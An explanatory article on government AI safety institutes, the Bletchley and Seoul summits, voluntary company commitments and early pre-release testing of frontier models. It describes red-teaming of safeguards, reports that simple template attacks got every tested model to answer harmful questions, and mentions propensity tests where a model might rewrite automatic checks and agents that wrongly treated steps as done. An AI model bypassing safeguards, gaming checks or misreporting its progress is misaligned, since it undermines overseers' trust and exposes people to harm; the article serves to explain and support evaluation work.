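# Government AI safety institutes and international summits as evaluators of frontier AI models before binding law

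## What a frontier model evaluation is, and what governments had before November 2023

Government AI safety institutes are public bodies that test the most capable artificial intelligence models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. Britain announced the first in October 2023, and the United States soon followed. The British institute, originally the AI Safety Institute, was renamed the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. The American one, originally the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Neither began with the legal power to demand access to a model. Developers gave them access, mostly under voluntary agreements, and many of the promises behind that access date from a series of international summits that began at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. Binding laws came later, and people still disagree about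 how far voluntary testing can substitute for regulation.

### Frontier models and the tests

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. GO-Science, the British government's science office, used much the same definition in October 2023, when it mostly meant very large neural networks of the kind behind chatbots. A model that was at the frontier in 2023 is far behind it now, so an evaluator who wants to test models before release has to guess which ones will qualify. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the AI Security Institute's account of its first year, describes using the computing power that went into training as one guide, since more computing tends to produce a more capable model. The institute conceded that this could miss other systems that pose risks.

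An evaluation is a structured test of a frontier model. It can measure what the model can do, how well its protections hold, or what it tends to do when left to choose.

The clearest example of a capability evaluation is the "capture the flag" exercise, a format from hacking contests that UK AISI uses heavily. The evaluator hides a "flag" in a target computer system and connects the model to tools, with software that feeds it instructions and helps it recover from errors. The model then works as an agent, taking a series of steps without human direction. Returning the flag shows that the model got in, so a program can score the attempt automatically. For chemistry or biology, UK AISI relies more on written questions, and a second AI model grades the answers against an expert's marking scheme. The institute also runs uplift studies, which measure how much better people do at a task with the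 model than with existing tools such as internet search. These studies come closest to real use, but they are slow and need harmless tasks that still reveal something about harmful ones.

Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Experts test them by red-teaming, which means trying to get around them. An expert might split a particular crime into steps and ask the model for help with each. When the model refuses, the expert rewords the request or tries a known trick for getting past refusals, and records what gets through. A refusal is a good result in a safeguard test, but it is a problem in a capability evaluation because it hides what the model can do.

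A propensity evaluation measures what a model chooses to do rather than what it is able to do. For example, an evaluator might ask a model to repair a program so that it passes a set of automatic checks, but make the honest repair very hard and leave the checks open to editing. The evaluator then counts how often the model rewrites the checks, which any competent coding model is able to do. Governments had few evaluations of this kind in 2023. The closest Britain came was a partnership with Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), the forerunner of UK AISI, announced the partnership in its second progress report on 30 October.

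### Why a failed test proves little

A model that captures the flag has shown that it can, but one that fails may lack the ability, or it may have refused, lacked a tool it needed, or received poor instructions. Evaluators try to rule out those other explanations through elicitation, which means using prompting, tools and computing budget to bring out a model's full ability. The methods listed by the AI Security Institute include rewriting prompts, adjusting settings such as the one that controls how random the answers are, training the model further on similar tasks, breaking through its safeguards, and building software around it that lets it use files or the internet and query itself repeatedly.

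An evaluation gives a lower bound on what a model can do. The result that matters for judging risk is the best one a determined attacker could get with any set-up available to them, but the evaluator sees only the best result from the set-ups there was time to try. If the evaluator has tried hard, including the things an attacker would try, the two results may be close, and a model's failure is then decent evidence that it cannot do the task. Failure after an afternoon of testing means very little. UK AISI wrote that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to be near the ceiling of a model's abilities.

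Tuning the set-up on the same tasks used for scoring causes the opposite error, overstating what the model can do. The usual remedy is to tune on one set of tasks and score on another. If a hard task has milestones along the way, partial credit gives some record of how close a model that fails came to completing it.

Evaluations take time, and a company with a launch date may not be able to allow much. UK AISI outlined three levels of effort, which it described as an ideal still in progress. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting, but give low confidence that they have drawn out the model's best performance. If the results are worrying, the second level adds a week or two of manual elicitation and some red-teaming by experts. The deepest level, with full red-teaming and perhaps an uplift study, takes several weeks.

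It also takes the developer's cooperation. The institute asked for three things that an outsider with an ordinary account doesn't get: a "helpful-only" version of each model (a copy without the training that makes it refuse), the ability to switch safeguards off, and the ability to train the model further.

### What governments lacked in 2023

In mid-2023, developers held the models, most of the expertise and nearly all of the evidence. When the investor Ian Hogarth arrived in June to lead the British government's new AI taskforce, its technology department had about 1,500 civil servants, only one of whom was a frontier AI researcher, with three years' experience. Hogarth reported this in the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), which also quoted Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, on official expertise: "there's no one in the government who could get it right."

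The British prime minister made the political case for government testing on 26 October. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) said that the only people testing the safety of AI were the organisations developing it, and that the country should not rely on them "marking their own homework". He argued that companies had reasons to hurry because they were racing each other, and that only governments could properly assess risks to national security. UK AISI later repeated the point about national security, explaining that a state evaluator can build secret information about threats into its tests.

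Sunak's first claim was a little too strong. ARC Evals, a non-profit, had already checked, before release, whether OpenAI's and Anthropic's models could copy themselves and keep running without human help. But it did so with the developers' cooperation, which tends to support the wider complaint.

Sunak also concluded that Britain should not rush to regulate, asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something "we don't yet fully understand". On this view, testing comes first and law may follow. But Sunak did not say how much understanding would be enough, so his argument could justify waiting for a long time.

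Britain's answer was the Foundation Model Taskforce, which began with an initial £100 million. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* presented it as a successor in spirit to the body that had bought Covid vaccines. Hogarth, who led the taskforce, reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. On 7 September it was renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce, and ministers told the UK Parliament that the change recognised its role in evaluating risk at the frontier. Its advisory board included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano and the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

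Hogarth measured progress by the research team's combined years of frontier experience, which rose from 3 in June to 50 by early September and 150 by the end of October. This measured hiring rather than testing. To run tests, the taskforce needed access to models, and the official accounts of that access differ slightly. In June several large companies had promised the British government "early and deeper access"; the first progress report named Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. Sunak spoke on 26 October as if the companies had already granted privileged access. Four days later the Frontier AI Taskforce wrote that it had been working with them since June "to secure" it. Most likely, some access existed but the terms were unsettled. By 30 October, Sunak had announced that a permanent institute would take over the taskforce's work.

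### The White House commitments

The American government had also started with promises from companies. On 21 July 2023 President Joe Biden brought seven companies to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They agreed to eight commitments. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains the full text.

The first is the one that bears on testing. The companies committed to "internal and external red-teaming" of their models for misuse, societal risks and national security concerns. They promised a detailed testing regime for every major public release within scope, drawing on independent experts, with particular attention to:

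- biological, chemical and radiological weapons
- hacking
- what a model can do when connected to tools, including physical systems
- whether a model can copy itself
- bias and discrimination

In the second commitment, the companies promised to "work toward" sharing information about dangerous capabilities with each other and with governments. The other commitments covered the security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would need to run it), rewards for outsiders who report flaws, labels for AI-generated content, public reports on each model's limits, research on societal risks, and using AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

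The text is looser on outside testing than it first appears. The White House's fact sheet of the same day, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), states most plainly that testing would come before release and that independent experts would do part of it, but the red-teaming commitment itself sets no deadline. Companies could choose their own experts and did not have to give a model to a government. The commitments on particular models also applied only to those more powerful overall than the current industry frontier, with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples, so read literally they did not cover a new model that only equalled GPT-4. The AP's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) noted at once that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

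Eight more companies joined on 12 September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. The White House's announcement, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), called the commitments "an important bridge to government action". Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024, according to the White House. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

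### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023) on 30 October, two days before the Bletchley summit. Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models". Most of the order's sections concern other matters, such as workers, privacy and the government's own use of AI.

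The order defined these as models with at least tens of billions of parameters, trained on broad data and usable in many contexts. They also had to perform at a high level on seriously dangerous tasks, or be easily modified to do so. The order's examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model with these capabilities met the definition however well its safeguards blocked dangerous uses.

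Nobody can tell whether a model meets a definition like that without testing it, so the order used computing power as a stopgap. Until the Commerce Department set its own conditions, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetical operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of computing clusters also had to report if the cluster had fast enough internal connections and a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in about eleven and a half days.

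Developers had to report to the government on their training activities, who held the model weights, how they protected those weights, and the results of their own red-team tests. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, was to write guidance for those tests. Until it did, a company had to report only on the relevant tests it had conducted.

The legal force came from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute meant to ensure that American industry can supply the national defence. It lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of industrial capacity. The Commerce Department justified collecting safety test results on defence-supply grounds. It argued in the Federal Register (2024) that military equipment makers would need to build these models into their products, so the government had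 to know which models existed, whether they were reliable and secure, and what an enemy might do with them.

The Commerce Department sent a mandatory survey to developers on 26 January 2024, just before the deadline. In September it proposed a standing rule that would require developers to report every quarter on their activity in that quarter and their plans for the next six months. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) described the January survey as a pilot. The comment period closed on 11 October 2024.

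On 20 January 2025, the first day of his new term, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14148, which revoked 78 orders and memoranda, including Biden's AI order, Executive Order 14110. The White House published the text as *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), and a letter from Trump to Congress confirms the date. Many accounts credit the revocation to the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), signed three days later. The mistake is understandable because that order is about AI and states that it revokes existing AI policies. But it refers to Executive Order 14110 as already revoked and directs officials to review what agencies had done under it. The voluntary commitments of 2023 were never part of Biden's order, so the revocation did not end them.

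### Commitment, agreement, duty and licence

Public discussion often runs together four arrangements that give a government quite different things.

| Arrangement | What the company does | If the company stops | Position in late 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment | Promises certain conduct in public | Bad publicity, but no legal penalty | The White House commitments |
| Access agreement | Lets a particular evaluator test its models on agreed terms | The evaluator loses access; any remedy depends on the terms | Promised to the British taskforce, with details unsettled |
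| Reporting duty | Gives the government specified information | The government can enforce the duty in law | Executive Order 14110 |
| Licence | Waits for official permission before building or releasing a model | The government can block the model or penalise the company | None for frontier models in Britain or the United States |

A company could keep its White House commitment on outside testing by hiring consultants, without giving officials access to the model. An access agreement gives officials that access, but only for as long as the company is willing. Executive Order 14110 made reporting compulsory, but it only required developers to provide information. Once a developer had filed its reports, it could release a model regardless of what they contained.

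A government could have blocked a model only if it required a licence, and a licensing authority needs a standard for approving models. After a year of testing, the AI Security Institute still judged the science too immature for an evaluation to certify that a model was safe.

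## The Bletchley and Seoul summits, November 2023 to May 2024

The summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023 produced two documents. Every country present signed the Bletchley Declaration, a general statement about the risks of frontier AI. A smaller group of governments joined nine companies in a separate statement on testing, which British ministers relied on when they said the companies had agreed to let governments test models before release.

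### The Bletchley Declaration

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the declaration, including the United States, China, India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, Kenya and Nigeria. New Zealand joined in October 2024. The UK government published the text as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). It is mostly about frontier models. The signatories worried about deliberate misuse and about losing control of such models, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and accepted that there was "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm".

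The countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023 said that developers of frontier AI had "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing, and encouraged them to be open about how they planned to measure dangerous capabilities. The countries resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop their own policies, which could differ between countries. They also agreed to meet again in 2024.

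None of this was binding. Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the summit, told MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 8 November that the declaration was a communiqué and not a treaty (*Oral evidence*, 2023). He said that even the meaning of "frontier AI" had been contentious beforehand, and that negotiators had to keep the text fairly high-level to get everyone's agreement. The countries also backed a scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio, which became the International AI Safety Report.

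### The testing statement

On the second day, Sunak chaired the session on testing. Ten countries took part (Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States), along with the European Union. The companies taking part were the seven that had made the first White House commitments, plus Mistral, a French developer of open models, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

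Chinese officials did not attend the session and spent the day in a parallel meeting of ministers on the scientific report. Clifford denied that there had been any disagreement. He said the session was always meant for countries with shared values and long-standing security cooperation, because the testing would be intrusive. He added that Chinese AI companies had no customers outside China and Western ones had none inside it.

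*Safety Testing* (2023), the statement published by the UK government, is cautiously worded. Participants "recognised the importance" of governments and developers collaborating to test the next generation of models, and acknowledged that tests for dangerous capabilities should take place before and after deployment. Developers accepted a responsibility to "devise and conduct safety testing" themselves. Governments recognised an "increasing role for seeing that external evaluations are undertaken", which they could fill by making sure someone else ran the tests.

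That role also applied to models developed within each government's own country. Most of the nine companies developed their models in the United States, so the text gave Britain a rather weak claim to test them, although it preserved the responsibilities of governments wherever a model is deployed. The text contains no promise by any company to hand over an unreleased model, and it does not use the word "access".

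Ministers described a much firmer agreement. One told the House of Commons that Britain had secured "an agreement on Government-led testing pre-deployment of the models", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023). Clifford told MPs that the statement itself showed the companies agreeing to provide access, though he acknowledged that legally they could in theory "renege and walk away from it tomorrow". The companies may well have said more in the closed session than the British government wrote down. By May 2024 the UK AI Safety Institute wrote more modestly that the companies "agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations".

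### What the statement left open

The statement referred to "frontier" models and "the next generation" but did not list the models it covered or define them by size or capability. Clifford expected "the next generation" to mean the models due in 2024, which he thought would cost between 10 and 100 times as much as GPT-4. But a company that released a modest upgrade could reasonably argue that the statement did not cover it.

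Clifford told MPs that governments should be able to test a model in whatever form the public would get it, a principle the text does not include. They would use a chat window if the developer planned a chatbot, train the model further if customers could do so, and get the whole model if the developer meant to release it. He said Britain was not asking for the weights of models that the public would only reach through a chatbot.

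According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), British officials had already requested full access to model weights in the summer of 2023, and the companies refused to consider it. The companies feared that other governments would demand the same, and they had spent millions of dollars protecting the weights from theft. The officials soon realised that they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface, so they dropped the request and privately conceded that it had been a mistake.

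Companies could watch the tests because the models would run on their computers. Some researchers worried that a developer who knew the questions could adjust a model to pass. As a compromise, the companies agreed to keep no logs of the institute's tests and not to require individual testers to identify themselves, while the testers agreed not to type in classified information. A tester could instead ask for help with a harmless virus, on the reasoning that a model able to give detailed advice about it could do the same for a dangerous one.

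The principle of testing models in their public form still falls short of the access UK AISI wanted after its first year of testing. For example, UK AISI wanted access to helpful-only models, which are never released to the public.

The statement also set no minimum period for testing, so testing a model one day before launch would satisfy it. Clifford pointed out that OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 when it had no serious rival in chatbots. He expected much stronger commercial pressure to release the next model quickly.

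The participants also did not agree on what should happen after a bad test result. Governments planned to share results with other countries where a model would be deployed, when they could do so safely. But the statement did not require a developer to fix a dangerous model or delay its release, and it gave no government the power to compel either.

### The access dispute of early 2024

By February 2024, the companies wanted to know how long the tests would take and what would happen if UK AISI found a fault, China Daily reported, relaying the Financial Times. People close to the companies stressed that the tests could not legally oblige the companies to change or delay a product, and urged the institute to work faster.

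The government replied that it would share findings with developers "as appropriate" and, where it found risks, "would expect them to take any relevant action ahead of launching". MSPoweruser's *Tech giants like Microsoft, OpenAI want clearer rules for AI models* also reported that Google DeepMind acknowledged working with the institute and said it wanted to help build robust evaluations and best practices. OpenAI and Meta declined to comment.

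In late April, Politico reported a more serious allegation, that three of four major developers had still not given the institute access to their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) repeated the claim, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* identified the three as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Only Google DeepMind had provided access. People with knowledge of the matter later told TIME that UK AISI had tested Google's Gemini Ultra before its launch, which fits this account.

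The testing statement is so loose that it is hard to name a sentence the other three companies violated. The case against OpenAI and Anthropic is somewhat stronger, because they had also made the earlier promise that Sunak announced in June 2023. But his phrase was "early or priority access", and a company could claim to have met the "priority" half by giving officials good access to a model already on sale. If Politico was right, the companies fell well short of what British ministers had told the public to expect.

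In May, MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wrote in *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024) that the institute's reported difficulties were, "if accurate, a major concern". They saw value in testing models already on the market, but thought releasing new ones without the promised assessment would undermine the institute's mission.

The MPs asked the government to disclose which models UK AISI had tested before release, what it had found, and whether developers had made changes or declined to. They also asked ministers to name any company that had refused access and publish its reasons. Computer Weekly reported these demands in *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs* and asked the technology department whether it had tested every model the companies had agreed to provide. The department did not respond. When the magazine had earlier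 asked whether voluntary commitments were enough given the trouble over access, the department said that the new agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves".

### The Frontier AI Safety Commitments

Britain and South Korea co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. On the first day they announced that sixteen companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included all nine companies from the Bletchley testing session: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. The other seven were Cohere, G42, IBM, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. Zhipu is Chinese, and the testing statement had not included China. Nvidia, Magic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.ai, joined in February 2025 (MLex, 2025).

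Each signatory of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) promised to publish a frontier safety framework, a written policy on which capabilities would be dangerous and what the company will do when a model reaches them. The deadline was the next summit, planned for France in early 2025, and not every company met it. The signatories also reaffirmed a list of "best practices" that closely follows the White House commitments of 2023.

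Under Clause I, on risk assessment, companies will assess a model's risks before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They should also consider, again "as appropriate", evaluations by independent evaluators, the government of the country where they are headquartered, or other bodies that government approves. None of the sixteen companies was headquartered in Britain, unless Google DeepMind is counted separately from Google, so UK AISI qualified only as one of the "other bodies".

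Under Clause II, each company will set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". A company might, for instance, set a threshold at a model that could give a novice serious help with a biological weapon. It must then check whether a model has crossed the threshold and how close others are to it. It should take advice from "trusted actors", including its home government as appropriate, and explain how it chose the thresholds, with specific examples. Companies can define thresholds by capability, estimated risk, safeguards or deployment setting, but it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached".

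Under Clause III, each company will explain how it intends to keep risks within the thresholds, for example by changing how a model behaves or protecting unreleased weights. Under Clause IV, it will set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. Clause IV also contains the strongest promise in the document, in which companies commit, "in the extreme", "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep the risks below the thresholds. This goes further than anything in the White House commitments or the Bletchley statement.

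However, the company itself judges whether its mitigations are good enough. It can also move the threshold, since the introduction to the commitments allows a company's approach to "evolve" as long as it explains the change publicly. A developer whose model is close to the threshold could therefore raise it, publish its reasons and still comply with the commitments.

Under clauses V and VI, which cover investment and internal accountability, companies will keep improving their ability to carry out the earlier commitments and will assign people and sufficient resources to that work.

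Clauses VII and VIII cover openness. Companies will report publicly on how they carry out the commitments, unless doing so would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They should still share the withheld details with trusted actors, including home governments, as appropriate. They will also explain how, "if at all", outsiders help to assess their models, their frameworks and their compliance with those frameworks, so a company could meet this last commitment by stating that no outsider is involved.

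### What the governments agreed at Seoul

The leaders of the ten countries at the Bletchley testing session, together with the European Union, signed a Seoul Declaration and an annex. The annex, which the UK government published as *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), concerns the new public institutes. The leaders wanted the institutes' methods to be compatible and listed steps that they "may" take, such as sharing information about models' capabilities and risks, creating evaluations together and monitoring safety incidents.

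They also stated a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners". The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) described this more strongly in a headline, as an agreement to launch the first international network of AI safety institutes. The annex set no date, budget or membership rules, but governments founded the Network later that year.

Ministers from a wider group of countries met on 22 May. Twenty-seven countries and the European Union agreed to work together to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would be unacceptable without safeguards, according to Computer Weekly. They aimed to develop proposals with companies, academics and civil society groups for discussion before the French summit, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Common thresholds would have made the company commitments much firmer,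 but Tech Monitor noted that no precise shared definition existed in May 2024.

### Companies set the limits, governments check

The UK government's October 2023 paper *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* already contained the basic design of the Seoul commitments. Under this design, a company decides in advance which risks would be too great, commits to particular protections at each threshold, and prepares to pause if those protections are not ready. A few developers had begun to write such policies before the summit. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the non-profit METR (formerly ARC Evals), compared three of them and found that each set conditions for halting development and deployment.

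Setting risk thresholds in advance is supposed to help because a developer with a finished model and a launch date has a strong incentive to find its risks acceptable. Published thresholds also let outsiders test a company's claims. If a company commits not to release a model with a certain capability unless it has certain protections, a government institute can measure the capability, try to break the protections and compare its results with the company's. This only works if the institute can get the model in time, which was still in dispute in the spring of 2024. The commitments did not settle that dispute, since they did not assign anyone to check compliance.

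Supporters had reasonable grounds for starting this way. The science of evaluation was so young that nobody knew how to write a good legal threshold. Emran Mian, the senior official who gave evidence alongside Clifford, told MPs that there was still "a lot to learn" about evaluation. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued, as Sunak had, for testing before regulating. Models were also changing quickly, and a company can revise a policy much faster than a parliament can amend a law. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at the University of Toronto, praised the Seoul commitments for "offering flexibility to allow for change as the landscape evolves".

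Britain had no AI statute either. When MPs asked the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, whether to expect an AI bill in that parliamentary session, she said no and cited the "landmark agreement" on testing as part of what the government was doing instead, according to UK Parliament. A voluntary text could also cover companies in China and the United Arab Emirates that no British or American law was likely to govern. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, expected the text to speed up the creation of shared standards and help the public judge individual companies. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) includes his comments and Hadfield's.

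Critics objected that companies faced no penalty for breaking their commitments. At Bletchley, Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had said that voluntary commitments "will not be meaningful without more accountability", a comment the British government included in its own press release, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023). The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against corporate concentration, made a similar criticism in *Rishi Sunak's AI plan has no teeth*. The institute's Max von Thun wanted governments to legislate rather than let large technology companies take the lead.

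A penalty alone would not solve the separate problem of companies choosing their own limits. A company could keep its commitments while setting its thresholds so high that no model would ever reach them. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, welcomed the text but said it did not address where the thresholds should be set or whether the mitigations were sufficient. The post warned that if a company wrote a "basically meaningless" policy, "people might not notice". It also expressed regret that the commitments did not mention the risks of a company using a powerful model internally before release, when the model might already be helping to build the next one.

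Several supporters shared part of this worry and saw the commitments as a step towards law. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said they helped "lay the foundation for concrete domestic regulation", and Bengio said that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany them. The British government had already said in February 2024 that it would consider binding requirements for developers of the most powerful systems, and that voluntary measures would probably be "incommensurate to the risk" from the most advanced capabilities.

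## The first government tests of unreleased models, 2024

UK AISI was already testing models while ministers and companies argued over access. It had evaluated 16 models by November 2024, according to *Our First Year*, by its director, Ilott, and chief technology officer, Leung. TIME reported that at least three of these were frontier models that the institute tested before launch: Gemini Ultra, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Two people with knowledge of the Gemini Ultra test said it found no significant new risks.

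Three exercises produced detailed public results. In April 2024 UK AISI tested five models that the public was already using. Later that year it worked with the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) to test an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then o1, both before release. In its database entry *o1*, the research organisation Epoch AI ranks the model first of 86 at its release but 124th of 248 by 2026. The scores are therefore a poor guide to current models, but the reports show how a government evaluation works.

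### From a risk to a report

The AI Security Institute first chose to test for the risks that could do the most damage, favouring areas where the state has special knowledge and avoiding work that others were already doing. In its first year, its work covered chemical and biological misuse, hacking, models acting autonomously, effects on people and society, and safeguards. Staff then tried to map how a model's abilities could lead to actual harm. If the attacker is inexperienced, for example, the test questions should resemble a novice's, and staff might take them from recorded conversations between novices and AI systems.

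Next, the evaluator builds tasks. Public tasks often come with records of how well people did, but the answers may be in a model's training data. For the two joint tests, UK AISI therefore combined 15 public hacking tasks from a student competition with 32 private ones. Experts rated the skill each task required on a scale that went up to that of a well-resourced nation state. A "technical non-expert" task suited someone like a software engineer with little knowledge of security, and an "apprentice" task suited someone with one to three years in the profession.

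Before it receives a model, UK AISI tries to write down its methods and the kinds of claims it expects to make, and to draft its report. The institute likened this to preregistration, in which scientists commit to an analysis before they see the data. Staff can't finish the prompts until they have the model, because they have to tune the prompts on it.

The developer then opens access for a limited period. UK AISI gives each company and each exercise a code name and restricts information to the staff who need it. It also wants to talk regularly with the developer's own testers, who know how to get the model to perform at its best, and to see their results so it can check its own against them.

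Elicitation begins once the model is available. In their joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) first ran a separate set of practice tasks and read through the results for problems that might be limiting the model's performance. They then adjusted the prompts and the software before running the tasks that counted toward the final results.

In many of those tasks, the model acted as an agent, working in a loop. The evaluator's software sends the model a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of the steps so far. The model replies with a command, which the software runs on an isolated virtual computer. The software adds the output to the record and sends it all back to the model. The loop continues until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit, which was 100 messages in the American hacking tests.

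In its tests of April 2024, UK AISI used a second model to grade written answers and compared its marks with those of human experts. The grading model almost never accepted an answer that the experts had marked wrong, but it was less reliable on partly correct answers. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, was 0.8 between human graders and only 0.52 between human graders and the model.

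Evaluators also have to decide how many attempts to allow. "Pass@1" is the average success rate on a single attempt, while "Pass@10" is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in ten attempts. Pass@10 is often a better measure of hacking risk, because an attacker can usually see whether an attack worked and try again if it didn't.

Evaluators interpret a model's score by comparing it with the scores of human experts and older models. Comparison with an older model that people have used for months gives some idea of what the new one would add. But these comparisons can mislead, since a test set-up that suits one model may hamper another.

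Finally, the evaluator reports to the developer. In both joint tests, the institutes shared their first findings with the company before release. They gave the public less information, and published it only after release, four weeks later for Claude and about two weeks later for o1. UK AISI withheld its biology findings from the public both times. Ilott and Leung explained that results often contained sensitive material. According to TIME, UK AISI also often did not disclose whether a company had acted on its findings.

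### Inspect

UK AISI runs its tests on Inspect, software it built for its own use and released for free in May 2024. Inspect handles the tasks that most evaluations share, such as sending prompts, holding long exchanges with a model, running agents with tools and passing answers to a grader. By November, other governments and some leading developers were using it, and UK AISI was releasing dozens of ready-made evaluations for it.

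Shared software helps institutes test models together because a score depends on the test set-up as well as the model. Suppose two institutes write their own versions of the same hacking test. One version lets commands run for three minutes and helps the agent recover from errors, while the other stops commands after one minute and ends the attempt at the first mistake. The same model could get very different scores, and neither institute would easily find out why. If both use the same code, each can rerun the other's test and compare the settings line by line.

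For the joint tests, US AISI adapted two public collections of tasks to Inspect: Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from professional-level hacking competitions, and MLAgentBench, in which an agent tries to improve a small machine-learning model. The two institutes mostly ran different tasks and commented on each other's methods and findings. This gave them wider coverage but did little to show whether a second team would get the same score.

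### Five public models, May 2024

UK AISI's *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* presented the institute's first results in May 2024. It identified the five models only by colour, so outsiders could not tell which developer's model had done badly. According to UK AISI's *Fourth progress report*, the tests took place in April. UK AISI did not say how long they took, but they had no launch deadline. The institute attacked the models' safeguards using only standard queries.

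The institute wrote more than 600 private chemistry and biology questions that called for written answers. Some covered textbook biology, while others required knowledge from specialist papers, laboratory experience or an understanding of laboratory robots. Human experts answered questions from the same set, with web search and up to an hour per question. Most models did about as well as the experts. The Yellow model gave incomplete answers more often, and the Green model was slightly weaker than the experts overall. When asked to write code for laboratory robots, models sometimes used functions that did not exist.

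The human baseline relied on fairly few experts. Two answered the basic biology questions, three answered those in each of the chemistry and automation areas, and eleven split the advanced biology questions among them. UK AISI also acknowledged that the questions mainly tested how well a model could retrieve knowledge. A model that matches a biologist on these questions may still be little help to someone whose experiment keeps failing.

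The hacking tests used 83 public challenges for high-school students, 12 for university students and 10 private ones, with three attempts at each. The best models solved more than half of the high-school challenges. At university level they could sometimes work out what a compiled program did, but they made no progress on other kinds of problem. They did about as well on the private challenges as on the public ones, which suggests they had not simply memorised the solutions.

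UK AISI tested three models as agents. Two completed 20% to 40% of the software and reasoning tasks that would take a human expert less than an hour, and the third completed under 10%. No model completed any of the longer tasks, some of which would take a person up to 20 hours. Models often planned well but failed to test their work, and they sometimes proceeded as if they had finished a step when they had not. To check that its agent software was not causing the low scores, the institute tried it on GAIA, a public set of problems for AI assistants. The software scored 25%, against 32% for the best set-up available, so better software might have raised the results somewhat.

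The models did worst on the tests of their safeguards. Most of the four models refused most harmful requests when no one tried to trick them, although the model labelled Green complied with up to 28% of a private set. When UK AISI used simple attacks, such as placing the question inside a prepared template, every model complied with almost every harmful question at least once in five attempts. The same attacks barely reduced accuracy on harmless questions about similar subjects, so the harmful answers were probably accurate too.

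This finding was the firmest of the exercise because a successful attack shows that the safeguard can fail. UK AISI shared detailed findings with each developer and warned readers that its work gave no assurance that a model was "safe" or "unsafe".

### Testing to a deadline

In June 2024 Anthropic disclosed that UK AISI had tested the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before launch and had shared the results with US AISI. Hersey (2024), in *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute*, called the disclosure rare and understood that only Anthropic and Google DeepMind had supplied models to UK AISI by then.

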